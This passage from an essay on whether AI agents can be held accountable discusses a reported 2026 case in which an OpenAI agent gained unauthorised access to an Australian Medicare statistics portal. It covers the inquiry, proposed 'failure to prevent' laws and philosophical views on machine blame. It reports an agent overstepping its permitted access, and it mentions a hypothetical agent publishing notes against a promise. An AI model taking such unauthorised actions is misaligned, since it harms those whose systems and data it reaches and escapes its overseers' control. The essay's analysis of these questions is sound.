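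A case in Australia tested how far people would hold an AI agent accountable for its actions. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, when the company emailed a publicly available address.

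On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to", and that this should not have happened. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare breach "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed telling those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and conceded that it should have told them much sooner. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and so wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

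This was a clear example of justification, because Kwon gave the company's reasons, accepted that they were inadequate and promised to act differently. Nobody needed the agent's account to judge the delay, because people at OpenAI had decided when to tell the Australians. The access itself is harder to judge. Nobody directed the agent to enter the portal, which is evidence that OpenAI did not intend the access, but the boy did not intend the knot either, and it was still his fault. Whether OpenAI is at fault depends on whether it could have prevented the access and failed to take steps that it knew how to take.

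The Australian government is considering a crime defined in nearly those terms. In November it accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, including one that officials explore a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company could commit this offence if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The proposal describes the model as engaging in conduct, but only the company could be guilty. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027 and has not yet decided what the criminal law will contain.

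Existing law seems to have held neither the agent nor its developer accountable. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, but it is weak evidence because it is a partly AI-generated compilation of other outlets' reports. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, whom Bot Mutiny also quotes, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable,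 because the companies are so rich that it is almost impossible to fine them enough.

### Never, already or later?

Some philosophers think that no current kind of AI system could be accountable. Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral Zombies* (2021) that a being has to be able to feel in order to understand why hurting others is wrong. On her view, an algorithm that feels nothing may describe pain correctly, but it does not know what it would be inflicting. Her argument has the same weakness as other attempts to make experience a condition of rational agency, because no test of behaviour could settle whether a machine meets that condition. The argument also does less to excuse a machine from other duties. The sanctuary's agent might understand that publishing the notes breaks a promise to the staff without knowing how embarrassment feels.

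Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that some artificial agents are already accountable. In their view, an agent that interacts with its surroundings, changes its state without outside prompting and adapts its own rules can be a source of good or evil even if it has no mind, and we can "censure" it by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. But they do not claim that such an agent is responsible or deserves blame. Being accountable in their sense does not require that the agent can properly be asked to justify itself, and most people would call disconnecting a harmful program a precaution rather than censure.

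List's view, that machines might become accountable later, fits the evidence best. To be accountable, a machine would need to recognise moral reasons across many kinds of situation and act on them fairly reliably. It would also need to give explanations that match what controls its behaviour, and to last long enough, with enough memory, that people would be blaming the same entity that acted. None of this seems impossible, but solving unfamiliar games is not evidence that a machine meets these conditions. A machine could have an excellent capacity for reason and still fail to meet them, as the child does.

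In *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warn against making robots legal persons too soon, because people could use them to escape liability. A manufacturer might let a robot with no money take the blame, and the robot's victims would get nothing. Blame can also fall on the nearest human being. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs a collision. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

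Blaming a machine would not have to excuse anyone else, because one party's guilt need not reduce another's. If two burglars rob a house together, each is guilty of the whole burglary. The keeper would likewise remain at fault for giving an untested agent access to medical notes, even if the agent deserved blame for publishing them. Information Age reports that Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said of the Medicare incident that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". He compares the agent to a weapon, but his point would hold even if the agent were accountable. A ten-year-old is old enough to be prosecuted in England, but an adult who gave the child a loaded gun would still be at fault.
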